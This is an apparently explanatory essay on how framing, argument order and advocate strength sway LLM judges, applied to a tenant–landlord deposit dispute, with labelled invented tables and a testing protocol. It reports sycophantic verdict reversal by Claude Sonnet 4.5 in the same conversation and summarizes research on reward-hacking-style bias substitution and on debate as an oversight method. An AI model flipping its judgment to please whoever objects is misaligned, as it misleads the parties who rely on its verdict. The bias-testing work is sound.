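Only 0.6% of cases switched directly between "yes" and "no". Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and 60% were from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. A tester who counts only reversed winners would miss these changes. In the deposit dispute, a shift from "uncertain" to "no" could turn "not proven" into a finding against one party.

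#### Why reasoning models sometimes resist

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports the contrary finding. The researchers gave 20 models choices between gambles, described either by their odds and payoffs or by a list of past results. Wording the choices as gains or losses had little effect on reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a large effect on conversational models such as GPT-4.1. After comparing open models with different training, the researchers suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference.

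That could explain the large effects Chandramouli and Gernand found, because their models answered directly, with the thinking step turned off in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It doesn't explain the changes in advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that resisted framing on the gambles, yet its advice changed in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' cases.

The tasks probably explain this. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble, and after that the wording no longer matters. It can't calculate in the same way whether a 40% chance of winning justifies a lawsuit, because that depends on how much the person minds losing. Zhang and colleagues also offered "uncertain" as an answer, which made it easy for the models to change their answers.

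The deposit dispute contains both kinds of question. A reasoning model should get the same total for the deductions however the prompt describes them. There is much less reason to expect reasoning to help with deciding when the stain appeared, because that isn't a matter of arithmetic. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results support this caution. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the everyday conflicts when only the format of the instructions changed.

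### Questions that suggest an answer

A yes-or-no question has to name a possible answer, and the model judging it can favor that answer. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, built their legal questions from 294 short texts. For 200 of these, a model had to identify the legal issue in someone's story. For the other 94, it had to decide whether evidence was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. One story came from a person who wanted to sue a chain whose local branch had closed. The questions included "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?"

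The main results pool law with finance and medicine and cover nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters. With a neutral multiple-choice question, the models were right 55–62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70–90% when the question named the right answer and fell to 48–62% when it named a wrong one. On the yes-or-no questions, accuracy was only 52–61%, and no model answered every version of the questions correctly for even one text.

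That last result sounds worse than it is. Each text had more than 54 yes-or-no versions, and a model that independently got each one right 99% of the time would get all 54 right for only 58% of texts. Some versions are also hard to answer clearly: "No" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" could mean that it is one or that it isn't. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of framing bias.

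They also suggest that a slanted question does more harm than a slanted reason. When a prompt gave Mistral 7B a misleading reason but asked a neutral question, the model was right 85% of the time. When the question also named the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 35%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell much less, from 67% to 59%. This is a reason to check the wording of the question in a dispute at least as carefully as the statement of facts.

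A single word in the prompt can bias a model's answer even when arithmetic settles the question. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi asked six models to compare two people's totals. When the prompt contained "more", "less" or "equal", wrong answers leaned towards that word. Letting the models reason in free text reduced this bias more than requiring a fixed format did. It is therefore safer to ask "Whose evidence is stronger?" than "Is the landlord's evidence stronger?"

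When van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out the instruction to assign blame and let the models reply freely, the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. On unedited posts, moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%.

An instruction about tone can also affect the substance of a judgment. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to respond more receptively, its score for siding with the narrator rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When it answered first and then reworded its answer, the score was 0.48. If the losing party should receive a considerate explanation, the judge should decide the verdict before being asked to write that explanation.

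### Asking the question in both directions

One correction is to ask about each party's version in a separate session. For the stain, the two questions could be whether the evidence shows that it appeared during the tenancy, and whether the evidence shows that it was there before the tenancy began.

| Shown to have appeared during the tenancy? | Shown to have been there before? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
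| Yes | No | The judge accepts the landlord's account |
| No | Yes | The judge accepts the tenant's account |
| No | No | Neither account is proved, so the burden of proof decides |
| Yes | Yes | The judge has contradicted itself, perhaps by agreeing with each question |

A judge that tends to answer "no" would also produce the result in the third row. A useful check is to ask when the stain appeared and offer three answers: "before the tenancy", "during the tenancy" and "the evidence does not show". This is the neutral multiple-choice form used in Kim and colleagues' test. The order of the answers should vary between runs.

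The prompt can state both sides of a probability or a sum of money. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving the chances of both success and failure cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, close to the 7.1% disagreement between repeated runs of the same wording. Telling the models to work out the other probability and ignore the framing reduced the share only to 22.8%. A settlement question should therefore say that the tenant would recover $1,000 and the landlord would keep $800.

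A general instruction to be objective may do harm. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, this instruction raised the average share of changed decisions from between 22% and 32% to between 51% and 53%. Two coin tosses disagree half the time, so the instruction may have made these small models erratic rather than more sensitive to framing. The researchers' own method reduced changes, but it alters a model's internal calculations, which users of most commercial models can't do.

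### Retelling both accounts in the third person

Putting both accounts into the third person would remove the mismatch between the tenant's "I" and the landlord's "the Tenant". *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) offers some support for this, since it found that models were harder to persuade when they judged as observers than when they judged in the first person. But Hwang and colleagues found that shifting to the third person made their small models' decisions less stable, and in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test it changed more verdicts than any other edit. A third-person version may be fairer to both parties, but there is no evidence that it leads to more accurate verdicts.

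The retelling can also change who seems responsible. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite about 2,000 news articles, once as a summary and once as a story told by an assigned narrator. Two other models checked each version, and both found an unjustified change to who did what, or why, in 6.4% of the stories and 0.4% of the summaries.

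Where such a change affected the wrongdoer and had a clear direction, it reduced that person's responsibility about two-thirds of the time. Observers and helpers outside the event were the most lenient narrators, so asking for a neutral observer's version does not prevent the problem. In the deposit dispute, "the tenant spilled wine on the carpet" might become "wine got onto the carpet during the evening". A fact-checker would find nothing false in the second sentence. Among 562 stories that did not contradict the article, at least one checker found this kind of distortion in 34%, though both agreed on it in only 27.

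But summaries turned disputed claims into plain facts more often than stories did. "The tenant says the flat was clean" could become "the flat was clean", which decides the $250 cleaning charge before the judge has read any evidence. A retelling should therefore be a summary rather than a story, name who did what, and attribute every disputed claim. Each party should correct its own part, and the judge should also see the originals in a separate run.

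### Separating agreed from disputed facts

A more thorough correction is to separate the agreed facts from the disputed ones before asking for a verdict. Both parties agree that the tenancy lasted two years, that the deposit was $1,800 and that the landlord kept all of it. They disagree about when the stain appeared, whether the marks on the walls are ordinary wear and whether the tenant cleaned the flat.

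Some statements, such as "ruined" or "perfectly normal", are a party's description of the facts rather than agreed or disputed facts themselves. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update their beliefs, similarly separates what a poster did and what followed from the poster's excuses and justifications, so that researchers can tell the influence of facts from that of framing. In the deposit dispute, these descriptions could go in a third list, labelled as each party's argument.

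A model sorting the facts might list the landlord's point about the move-in checklist as agreed because the tenant has not answered it. But the tenant may not have seen the argument. Both parties should therefore approve the list of agreed facts, and anything they can't agree on should go under disputed facts in each party's own words.

None of these experiments measured whether such a list makes a judge's verdict more stable, but it should at least keep a summary from presenting a disputed point as settled. The list won't establish when the stain appeared. The verdict is most likely to depend on wording on that point, so the judge still needs to answer the question phrased in both directions.

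## How models decide between two legal parties

Suttle and Lillis had a model choose between two parties' rival arguments, which none of the experiments on wording did. The facts of each case stayed the same, but the winner often depended on who had written the arguments and which party came first.

### Fifteen appeals and four advocates

The 15 cases were appeals on which human judges had disagreed, five from each of three jurisdictions. The US cases were selected at random from a collection built for *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025). The others were the most recent split decisions of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and of the Irish Supreme Court.

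GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of every case. For five of the ten, the advocate saw only the facts and the legal issue. For the other five, it also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. The resulting 1,200 arguments were similar in length, so large differences in length can't explain why a judge preferred one advocate.

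In each trial, the researchers drew a case at random and then one argument for each party. The two arguments always came from different advocates. Every judge received the same prompts. The 20 judge set-ups formed ten pairs, and in most pairs the same model had more room to reason in one set-up than in the other.

### Measuring how much the advocate matters

With no agreed answers to mark the judges against, Suttle and Lillis measured how much the choice of advocate changed the result. Chance decided which side each advocate argued. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would therefore win about half of its trials. For two advocates, the researchers define a judge's pairwise persuadability as

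p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 of 100 trials, p₂ is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. Adding ½ gives the stronger advocate's win rate, 75%. The score is 0 when the advocates win equally often and 0.5 when one of them always wins.

Four advocates make six pairs. Population persuadability adds up the differences for all six and divides by twice the total number of trials:

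p_pop = Σ|m₁ − m₂| / 2n_total

The scores ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning to 0.20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning. Stronger advocates therefore typically won between 58% and 70% (71% in the paper) of the time. With the pair of advocates that each judge treated most unequally, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

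The formula slightly exaggerates small effects because it ignores which advocate won, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. A judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 over six pairs of 100 trials each, as if the "stronger" advocate had won 54% of the time. Every real score was at least twice the coin-toss score, and all were statistically significant.

### Reversing the parties

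To test the effect of order, the researchers reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, about 116 for each judge, with the parties reversed. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. The table shows seven of the 20 set-ups. Its last two columns help separate the effect of order from chance.

| Judge | Winner changed | First party won | Usual answer when no one argued | Changes expected from chance |
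|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 51% | 92% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | 93% | 7–13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 97% | 3–6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 26% | 41% | 94% | 6–11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 88% | 12–21% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 41% | 71% | 29–41% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 72% | 28–40% |

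Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano both ruled for the first party 51% of the time, but reversing the order of the parties changed about one in nine of Gemini's results and more than half of GPT-5-nano's.

Order usually matters most when two texts are close in quality, so equally skilled advocates might produce even more changes. Suttle and Lillis chose the pair with the widest gap in skill because it was the hardest test for an order effect.

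#### Which party gains

The paper lists eight set-ups with a significant preference for one slot, three for the first party and five for the second, but its results support only seven. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger thinking budget, whose 51% is well within what chance would produce. Of the other seven, two favoured the first party (DeepSeek's reasoning model and Qwen3-8B with thinking on) and five favoured the second (both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-32B with thinking on, Mistral Small and Magistral Small).

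The significance test also seems to miss some position preferences. It appears to treat a judge's 232 verdicts as independent, but a judge that picks the same party in both orders always gives each position one win, so only trials in which the winner changed with the order can show a preference. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget, the published rates imply 21 such trials. Whichever party came second won both times in 18 of them, and whichever came first did so in the other three. Flipping a fair coin 21 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in 700 tries, yet the paper's p-value for this judge is 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

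The same calculation for the other judges shows a significant lean in about 12 of the 20 set-ups, mostly towards the second party. This calculation also has a weakness, because all the trials come from 15 cases and a judge's verdict may change for the same reason each time a case is repeated.

It is also unclear whether the judges favored the argument that came second or the name that came last. After the two arguments, the prompt asked which party should prevail and named the parties in the same order, so reversing the arguments also reversed the names. A tester could separate the two effects by swapping the arguments while keeping the order of the names in the closing question fixed.

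### How much of this is chance?

Suttle and Lillis conclude that changing the order had an effect beyond the judges' ordinary instability. To measure that instability, they asked each judge to decide the cases repeatedly with no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its usual answer in only 3% of those runs, whereas reversing the parties' order changed the winner in 18% of trials.

That comparison overstates the gap, because two runs disagree when either one is unusual. The last column of the table gives the range of disagreement to expect between identical runs, based on the bounds derived earlier.

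Claude Sonnet 4.5's 18% is clearly above its range of 3% to 6%, even with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11% falls within its range of 8% to 15%, so chance could account for all of it. In 15 of the 20 set-ups, the share of results that changed was above the range, but only about five exceeded it by more than the margin of error. The researchers' claim therefore holds for some judges but is unproven for many others.

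Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers measured the judges' consistency without showing them any arguments. Seeing two competing arguments could make a judge more or less consistent. The right baseline would be to rerun the same two arguments in the same order.

The direction of the changes is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on that baseline. If order had no effect, changed results should favour each slot about equally. Claude Sonnet 4.5's split of 18 to 3 is strong evidence that order affected its verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's split of about 8 to 5 and GPT-5-nano's of about 35 to 32 show no lean. GPT-5-nano could have leant one way in some cases and the other way in the rest, or it could have been guessing, and either would give a losing party good reason to complain.

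Newer models may show less position bias when used as judges. Lukassen and colleagues found none in the five 2026 language models they tested, although all five had a verbosity bias when the better answer was the padded one. Their tests did not use legal material, and most of the models Suttle and Lillis used as judges date from 2025.

### Hearing one side and hearing both

GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest persuadability score of all 20 set-ups, but its verdicts were close to random. A low score means that the better advocate gains little advantage. This can happen because the judge has formed its own view of the case or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

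Suttle and Lillis separated the two possibilities by showing the judges an argument for only one side. Each judge first decided a case on the facts alone. It then read an argument written by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result, either in a new session or in the same conversation as its first answer. The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict.

| Judge | Persuadability, both sides heard | Changed verdict, new session | Changed verdict, same conversation |
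|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.11 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 0.10 | 11% | 55% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.20 | 93% | 69% |

The first four judges looked almost equally hard to persuade when they heard both sides. When they heard only one side, GPT-5.1 and Claude mostly kept their view in a new session, while Magistral and GPT-5-nano nearly always gave it up. Most likely, almost any argument persuaded the two weaker judges, so two opposing arguments cancelled out.

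Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically significant preference for one party in 13 of the 15 cases, regardless of which advocates argued them, compared with eight for GPT-5-nano. A persuadability score is therefore of little use without a flip rate.

The last column shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often when its own first answer was in the conversation. The rate of changed verdicts rose in all four Claude set-ups, by 31 to 59 percentage points. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. If the landlord loses the deposit dispute and types a reply into the same conversation, the model may reverse its verdict because the landlord objected. Any reply should go into a new session, along with both original submissions and the tenant's answer to that reply.

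#### A defendant's statement

Hearing one side had a much smaller effect in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, in which 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. They decided each case with and without a statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the severity of the verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of comparisons. Fifteen of the 20 models were harsher on average with the statement. Claude Opus 4.6 became more lenient in 8% of comparisons and harsher in 14%, while Gemini 3 Flash became more lenient in 15% and harsher in 5%.

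The two experiments used different kinds of text. Suttle and Lillis chose a legal argument against the judge's latest decision, written by a strong model to be as persuasive as possible on the law. The defendants' statements in the juror study were mostly emotional appeals and expressions of regret, and some simulated jurors treated regret as an admission. The juror study also didn't subtract the changes that repeating a prompt would cause. Still, a model may treat a tenant's polite "I'm sorry about the carpet" as a confession.

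#### Does argument improve the verdict?

Both parties have a right to be heard whether or not hearing them makes the verdict more accurate, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) had GPT-5-mini play a plaintiff who argued for "yes", a defendant who argued for "no" and a judge who chose between them. On 1,250 questions with known answers, four-fifths of them legal, this method was about as accurate as asking GPT-5-mini directly. Each of the three multi-agent methods they tried gave a different answer from the single model on roughly 7.5% to 10% of questions. When the plaintiff-and-defendant version disagreed with the single model, it was right 47% of the time.

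The plaintiff in that experiment always spoke first and last. The defendant was never given those positions, so it is unclear from the results whether the order favoured a "yes" answer. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026) tested a narrower change in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* and found a clearer gain. Adding a judge model to a debate between two model advocates made answers to contract questions more accurate in all three set-ups.

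### What the stronger advocates did better

A judge should reward better legal points, not better prose. Suttle and Lillis looked for signs that models did either and found weak evidence that better legal points mattered.

Their most direct test compared two versions of the same advocate, only one of which had seen the arguments from the real case. The versions therefore differed in what they knew but not in how well they wrote. The better-informed version won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. The margins were small, with win rates from 51% to 68%, and only the largest was statistically significant on its own.

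The study also compared US and Irish cases, assuming that models know US law better. If so, a judge that responds to legal content should be better at recognising a strong argument in a US case. Persuadability was lower for Irish cases than for US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. For Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on, the stronger advocate won about 76% of the US trials and 58% of the Irish ones. But the study used only five cases from each country, so the Irish appeals may just have given the advocates less to work with.

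Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of the 180, little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The model judges may be rewarding something that lawyers don't value, but two graduates who agreed so little are a poor standard for deciding that.

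#### More points or fewer

Making more separate points helped with some judges and hurt with others. All four Qwen set-ups and GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning significantly favoured the advocate with more points. Both Gemini 3 Pro set-ups and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning significantly favoured the one with fewer. The other 12 set-ups had no significant preference on this test. The effects were modest. The advocate with more points won 59% of the time with Qwen3-8B (thinking on) as judge and 43% with Gemini 3 Pro (smaller thinking budget).

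Because of the 300-word limit, arguments with more points had fewer words for each. The counts are rough. Two research assistants counted the points in 50 arguments and reached the same number for only one, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's counts for the full set. Splitting one complaint about the carpet into three may or may not help a landlord, depending on which model is judging.

Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law also won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn that the type of argument may not have caused the difference, since advocates tend to argue from a law's purpose when its wording is against them.

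### The same question, a different winner

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether models change their answer when the advocates and the order stay the same. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each of 500 split US appeals into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with instructions to make the two arguments equally strong. They asked three models each question 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 named each party the winner at least once on 10.6% of questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

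These figures are not comparable with flip rates, because a question counts as unstable if even one of its 20 runs gives a different answer. A judge that gave its usual answer 97% of the time on every question would be unstable on about 46% of them. For GPT-4o and Gemini, an unusually large share of the unstable questions had almost unanimous answers. Most parties would therefore get the same verdict on a second run.

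When a model rules for different parties in different runs of the same case, a party would have trouble showing which verdict was wrong. A legal expert read pairs of such conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had given more weight to one consideration in one run and to another in the next. If a deposit dispute produces one verdict for the tenant and one for the landlord, both are likely to come with respectable reasons.

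#### Models agree with each other more than with the court

GPT-4o sided with the party that had won the real appeal 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. The paper describes GPT-4o and Claude as slightly better than chance and Gemini as worse. That conclusion treats the 10,000 answers as independent, but they are 20 answers to each of 500 questions. Because the models mostly gave the same answer each time a question was repeated, the margin of error is closer to four percentage points than to one, and all three results are compatible with guessing.

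Agreement between the models was much higher, at 70% to 79%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models may have learned similar habits from similar training, or that o1's summaries may have favoured one party in each case, and every model responded to that. The second would be a framing effect, and using a different model as the judge would not remove it.

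The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three, about twice the number expected if the models' instability were independent. A second model is therefore a reasonable check on a close verdict that the first keeps changing, but it is weaker evidence when both models agree from the start.

### Do people favour the first speaker?

Order also affects human judges, so it would be unfair to expect models to be free of its influence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one written debate about a detective story and decide which suspect was guilty. In each debate, two AI debaters accused different suspects. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second.

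This looks like a large advantage for the first speaker, but it could equally mean that the stories in which the true accuser spoke first were easier. The researchers say that they balanced the speaking order to rule out other explanations, but they could not do so with only four stories, each run in only one order. The true accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among participants who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others, so even two stories with the same speaking order can differ by 22 points.

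Six models also judged the same 68 debates while the researchers were preparing them. A tally of their published verdicts shows almost the reverse of the human result. The models were right in 43% of verdicts when the true accuser spoke first and 63% when the true accuser spoke second. People may favour first speakers and models second speakers, or some stories may be easier for people and others for models. Neither pattern is good evidence of an order effect until someone tests each story with the speakers in both orders.

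The experiment's main result is more reliable because it compares versions of the same stories. The researchers rewrote one debater's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated returns to an opening point. These rewrites moved people's choices towards that debater by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewrites that changed at least one model's verdict, so an ordinary speech with these faults might have less effect.

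### What this means for each party

The party that brings a claim usually files first. If submissions go to the model in the order they arrive, a judge's preference for one position becomes a preference for claimants or for respondents. Of the seven set-ups with a significant lean in Suttle and Lillis's own results, five would favour respondents. In the deposit dispute the tenant is the claimant, so a judge such as Mistral Small, which gave the first party 35% of its verdicts, would help the landlord. The same judge would help the tenant in a claim for unpaid rent, where the landlord is the claimant.

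In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle says that the more persuadable a decision-maker is, the greater the advantage to people who can afford the best advocates. The experiment suggests that using a newer model may be enough to gain an advantage. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 come from the same company and both wrote 300 competent words, but GPT-5.1, the newer model, usually won by a wide margin. A landlord with a paid subscription could have that advantage over a tenant who uses an older free chatbot. The gap between a lawyer and a tenant who writes unaided may be wider still, but the experiment included no human advocates.

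Suttle also points out that a model used only for research and analysis still shapes the judge's decision, especially when the judge is short of time. Keeping a human in charge therefore reduces these risks but does not remove them.

#### One model and many judges

Human judges have leanings too, and an individual may fare no better before one of them than before a model. But different judges' leanings can offset each other, whereas a single model deciding every case applies the same leaning throughout. Suppose 1,000 evenly balanced disputes are split equally between two groups of human judges, one that finds for claimants 60% of the time and one that does so 40% of the time. Claimants win about 500 cases. If one model decides all the cases and finds for claimants 40% of the time, they win about 400, or 100 fewer.

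A constant lean is also harder to escape. A party who appeals might get a judge who leans the other way, but the same model would have the same lean at the second hearing. Switching to another company's model may help less than expected, because the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study often agreed with one another. A landlord with hundreds of tenancies could also learn from experience which arguments tend to work on the model, while a tenant with one deposit at stake could not.

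This contrast holds only if human errors are scattered. If most people favour the first speaker or are impressed by jargon, their errors will also fall on the same side, and having many judges won't cancel them out.

Anyone with access to a model can measure its bias, which helps the party it harms. A human judge who has read the landlord's submission first can't forget it and start again with the tenant's, but a model can do that in a new session within minutes. According to Legal Futures, Suttle and Lillis want anyone evaluating an AI tool for legal decisions to measure how persuadable it is and disclose the result. The disclosure should also include the results with the submissions in both orders, and a losing party should be able to see them for their own case.

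## Running the checks on one dispute and acting on the result

If a tester chooses the order, wording or judge after seeing the verdicts, that choice can determine who wins. So the tester in the deposit dispute should write down each choice, and the rule for accepting a verdict, before the first run.

### Preparing the dispute

The three deductions depend on different evidence, so each needs its own question. This example covers only the $850 for the carpet. Under the rule in the prompt, the landlord may keep the money only if the stain more likely than not appeared during the tenancy. The model is then asked when the stain appeared and can answer "during the tenancy", "before the tenancy" or "the evidence does not show". The landlord wins only if the model gives the first answer.

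Next, both parties approve a short statement of facts: the carpet has a stain, the parties disagree about when it appeared, and the tenant signed a move-in checklist that lists no stain. The tester asks the tenant to respond to the checklist, because the tenant's original submission didn't address it.

The tester then removes the headings from the landlord's submission and deletes passages that only repeat earlier ones. The landlord checks the cuts, and both parties see the result. The tester puts the checklist and the lease in the same place in every prompt and keeps the original submissions for comparison.

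The tester asks whether either party used a chatbot and picks a judge model from a different family. Every run uses the same model version and settings and starts in a new session. The landlord's submission comes first in 20 runs and second in another 20, and the order of the three possible answers varies in the same way in both sets.

Finally, the tester sets a rule for accepting the verdict, such as requiring the same party to win at least 16 of the 20 runs in each order. A judge that favoured one party in 90% of runs, whatever the order, would meet this rule about 92% of the time. A judge that picked the winner by tossing a coin would meet it less than once in 10,000 attempts.

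### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Judge's finding | Landlord first | Landlord second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the tenancy (landlord wins) | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| The evidence does not show (tenant wins) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Before the tenancy (tenant wins) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The landlord wins 85% of runs when first and 45% when second, so the order effect is 40 percentage points. Its standard error is

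√(0.85 × 0.15/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) ≈ 0.137

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 27 points, so the 95% interval runs from 13 to 67. This formula is rough for small samples. Newcombe's method, which suits them better, gives 10 to 62. If order made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. Order therefore very probably matters here, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 144 runs in each order.

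Averaged over both orders, the landlord won 65% of runs, with a margin of error of about 13 points. This slight lean towards the landlord fails the acceptance rule because the landlord won only 9 runs when their submission came second.

When the landlord's submission moved from second to first, the three-way answer "during" gained eight runs, six from "the evidence does not show" and two from "before". Order seems mainly to have affected whether the judge thought the landlord had proved its case, though the numbers are small.

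The table doesn't show when the stain appeared. All 40 runs used the same checklist and the same two accounts, so the landlord's 26 wins aren't 26 independent pieces of evidence. The 65% win rate also isn't the probability that the landlord is right. A judge that put that probability at 55% could answer "during" every time, because 55% is enough under the rule in the prompt.

The table also shows why one run in each order is too few. At these rates, the two runs would conflict 54% of the time, the tenant would win both 8% of the time, and the landlord would win both 38% of the time. A tester who saw the landlord win both might wrongly conclude that order had no effect.

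### Why corrections need testing together

Two corrections that each seem useless alone can change the result when combined. Suppose the tester also runs three other versions of the dispute, 40 times each. These numbers are also invented.

| Version of the submissions | Landlord's wins out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Originals | 36 (90%) |
| Repetition removed | 35 (87.5%) |
| Headings removed | 34 (85%) |
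| Both removed | 26 (65%) |

Removing only the repetition lowers the landlord's share by 2.5 points, and removing only the headings lowers it by 5. Removing both lowers it by 25 points, compared with 7.5 if the effects were additive. This could happen if either length or formatting alone were enough to make the landlord's case look stronger. A tester who tried the corrections only separately would have discarded both corrections.

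Forty runs per version are enough to show that the two changes together matter, since the 25-point fall has a margin of error of about 17 points. They are too few to show that the changes interact, because the extra 17.5-point fall combines the uncertainty of all four versions and so has a margin of about 23 points.

Five corrections that can each be on or off make 32 versions, which means 1,280 runs if each version is run 40 times. The larger problem is that a tester with 32 results can pick the one that suits them. The tester should name one fully corrected version in advance as the basis for the decision and use the others only to investigate why a result changed.

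#### When fixing one bias makes another worse

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a measured example from training a small Llama model. The researchers trained it on a reward model's scores and, in some runs, subtracted points for length. They used three penalty levels, one of them zero, and ran each four times.

With the strongest length penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

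The researchers also proved that a test on a fixed set of examples can't distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The tester also has to examine what the model produces after training with the correction, and measure other biases. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

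This is only an analogy for a dispute, because shortening a submission doesn't retrain the judge. But the parties can adapt to a word limit. The tenant might shorten "I'm fairly sure the stain was there when I moved in" to "The stain was there", which is more confident but less accurate. A service that introduces a word limit should therefore check how parties write under it, since old submissions won't show this effect.

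### What the strategies gain and cost

Soumik compared the plain prompt with eight other strategies and published full results for the plain prompt and four of the others. The table shows how much those four changed five judges' results compared with the plain prompt. MT-Bench measures agreement with human preferences, while each LLMBar pair has one clearly better answer.

| Strategy | Calls per comparison | Change on MT-Bench, points | Change on LLMBar, points |
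|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, with conflicts counted as ties | 2 | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Five scored criteria | 1 | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0.0 to +13.0 |
| All three together | 2 | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only strategy that never lowered a judge's score on either benchmark. Using all three strategies together produced the largest gain on MT-Bench, for Claude Sonnet 4, and the largest loss on LLMBar, for Llama 3.3-70B. Of the MT-Bench gains from the combination, only those for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant in both of Soumik's analyses after correction for multiple comparisons.

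Bias sometimes grew even when agreement with human raters improved. With the full combination, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. GPT-4o's preference for longer text grew, while its agreement barely changed. Human raters may reward some of the same features, so agreement with them is a poor measure of whether padding or headings affect a judge's decisions.

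For the deposit dispute, these results support asking the model for its reasoning and running the submissions in both orders, but not copying Soumik's five criteria, some of which may reward the landlord's extra length.

Cost is a weak reason to skip the checks. Soumik's full combination cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, with each comparison covering both orders. At those prices, the 40 runs would cost between 2 and 30 cents, though longer submissions would cost more. The time both parties spend approving the facts and the edits is a much larger burden.

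### Responding to an unstable verdict

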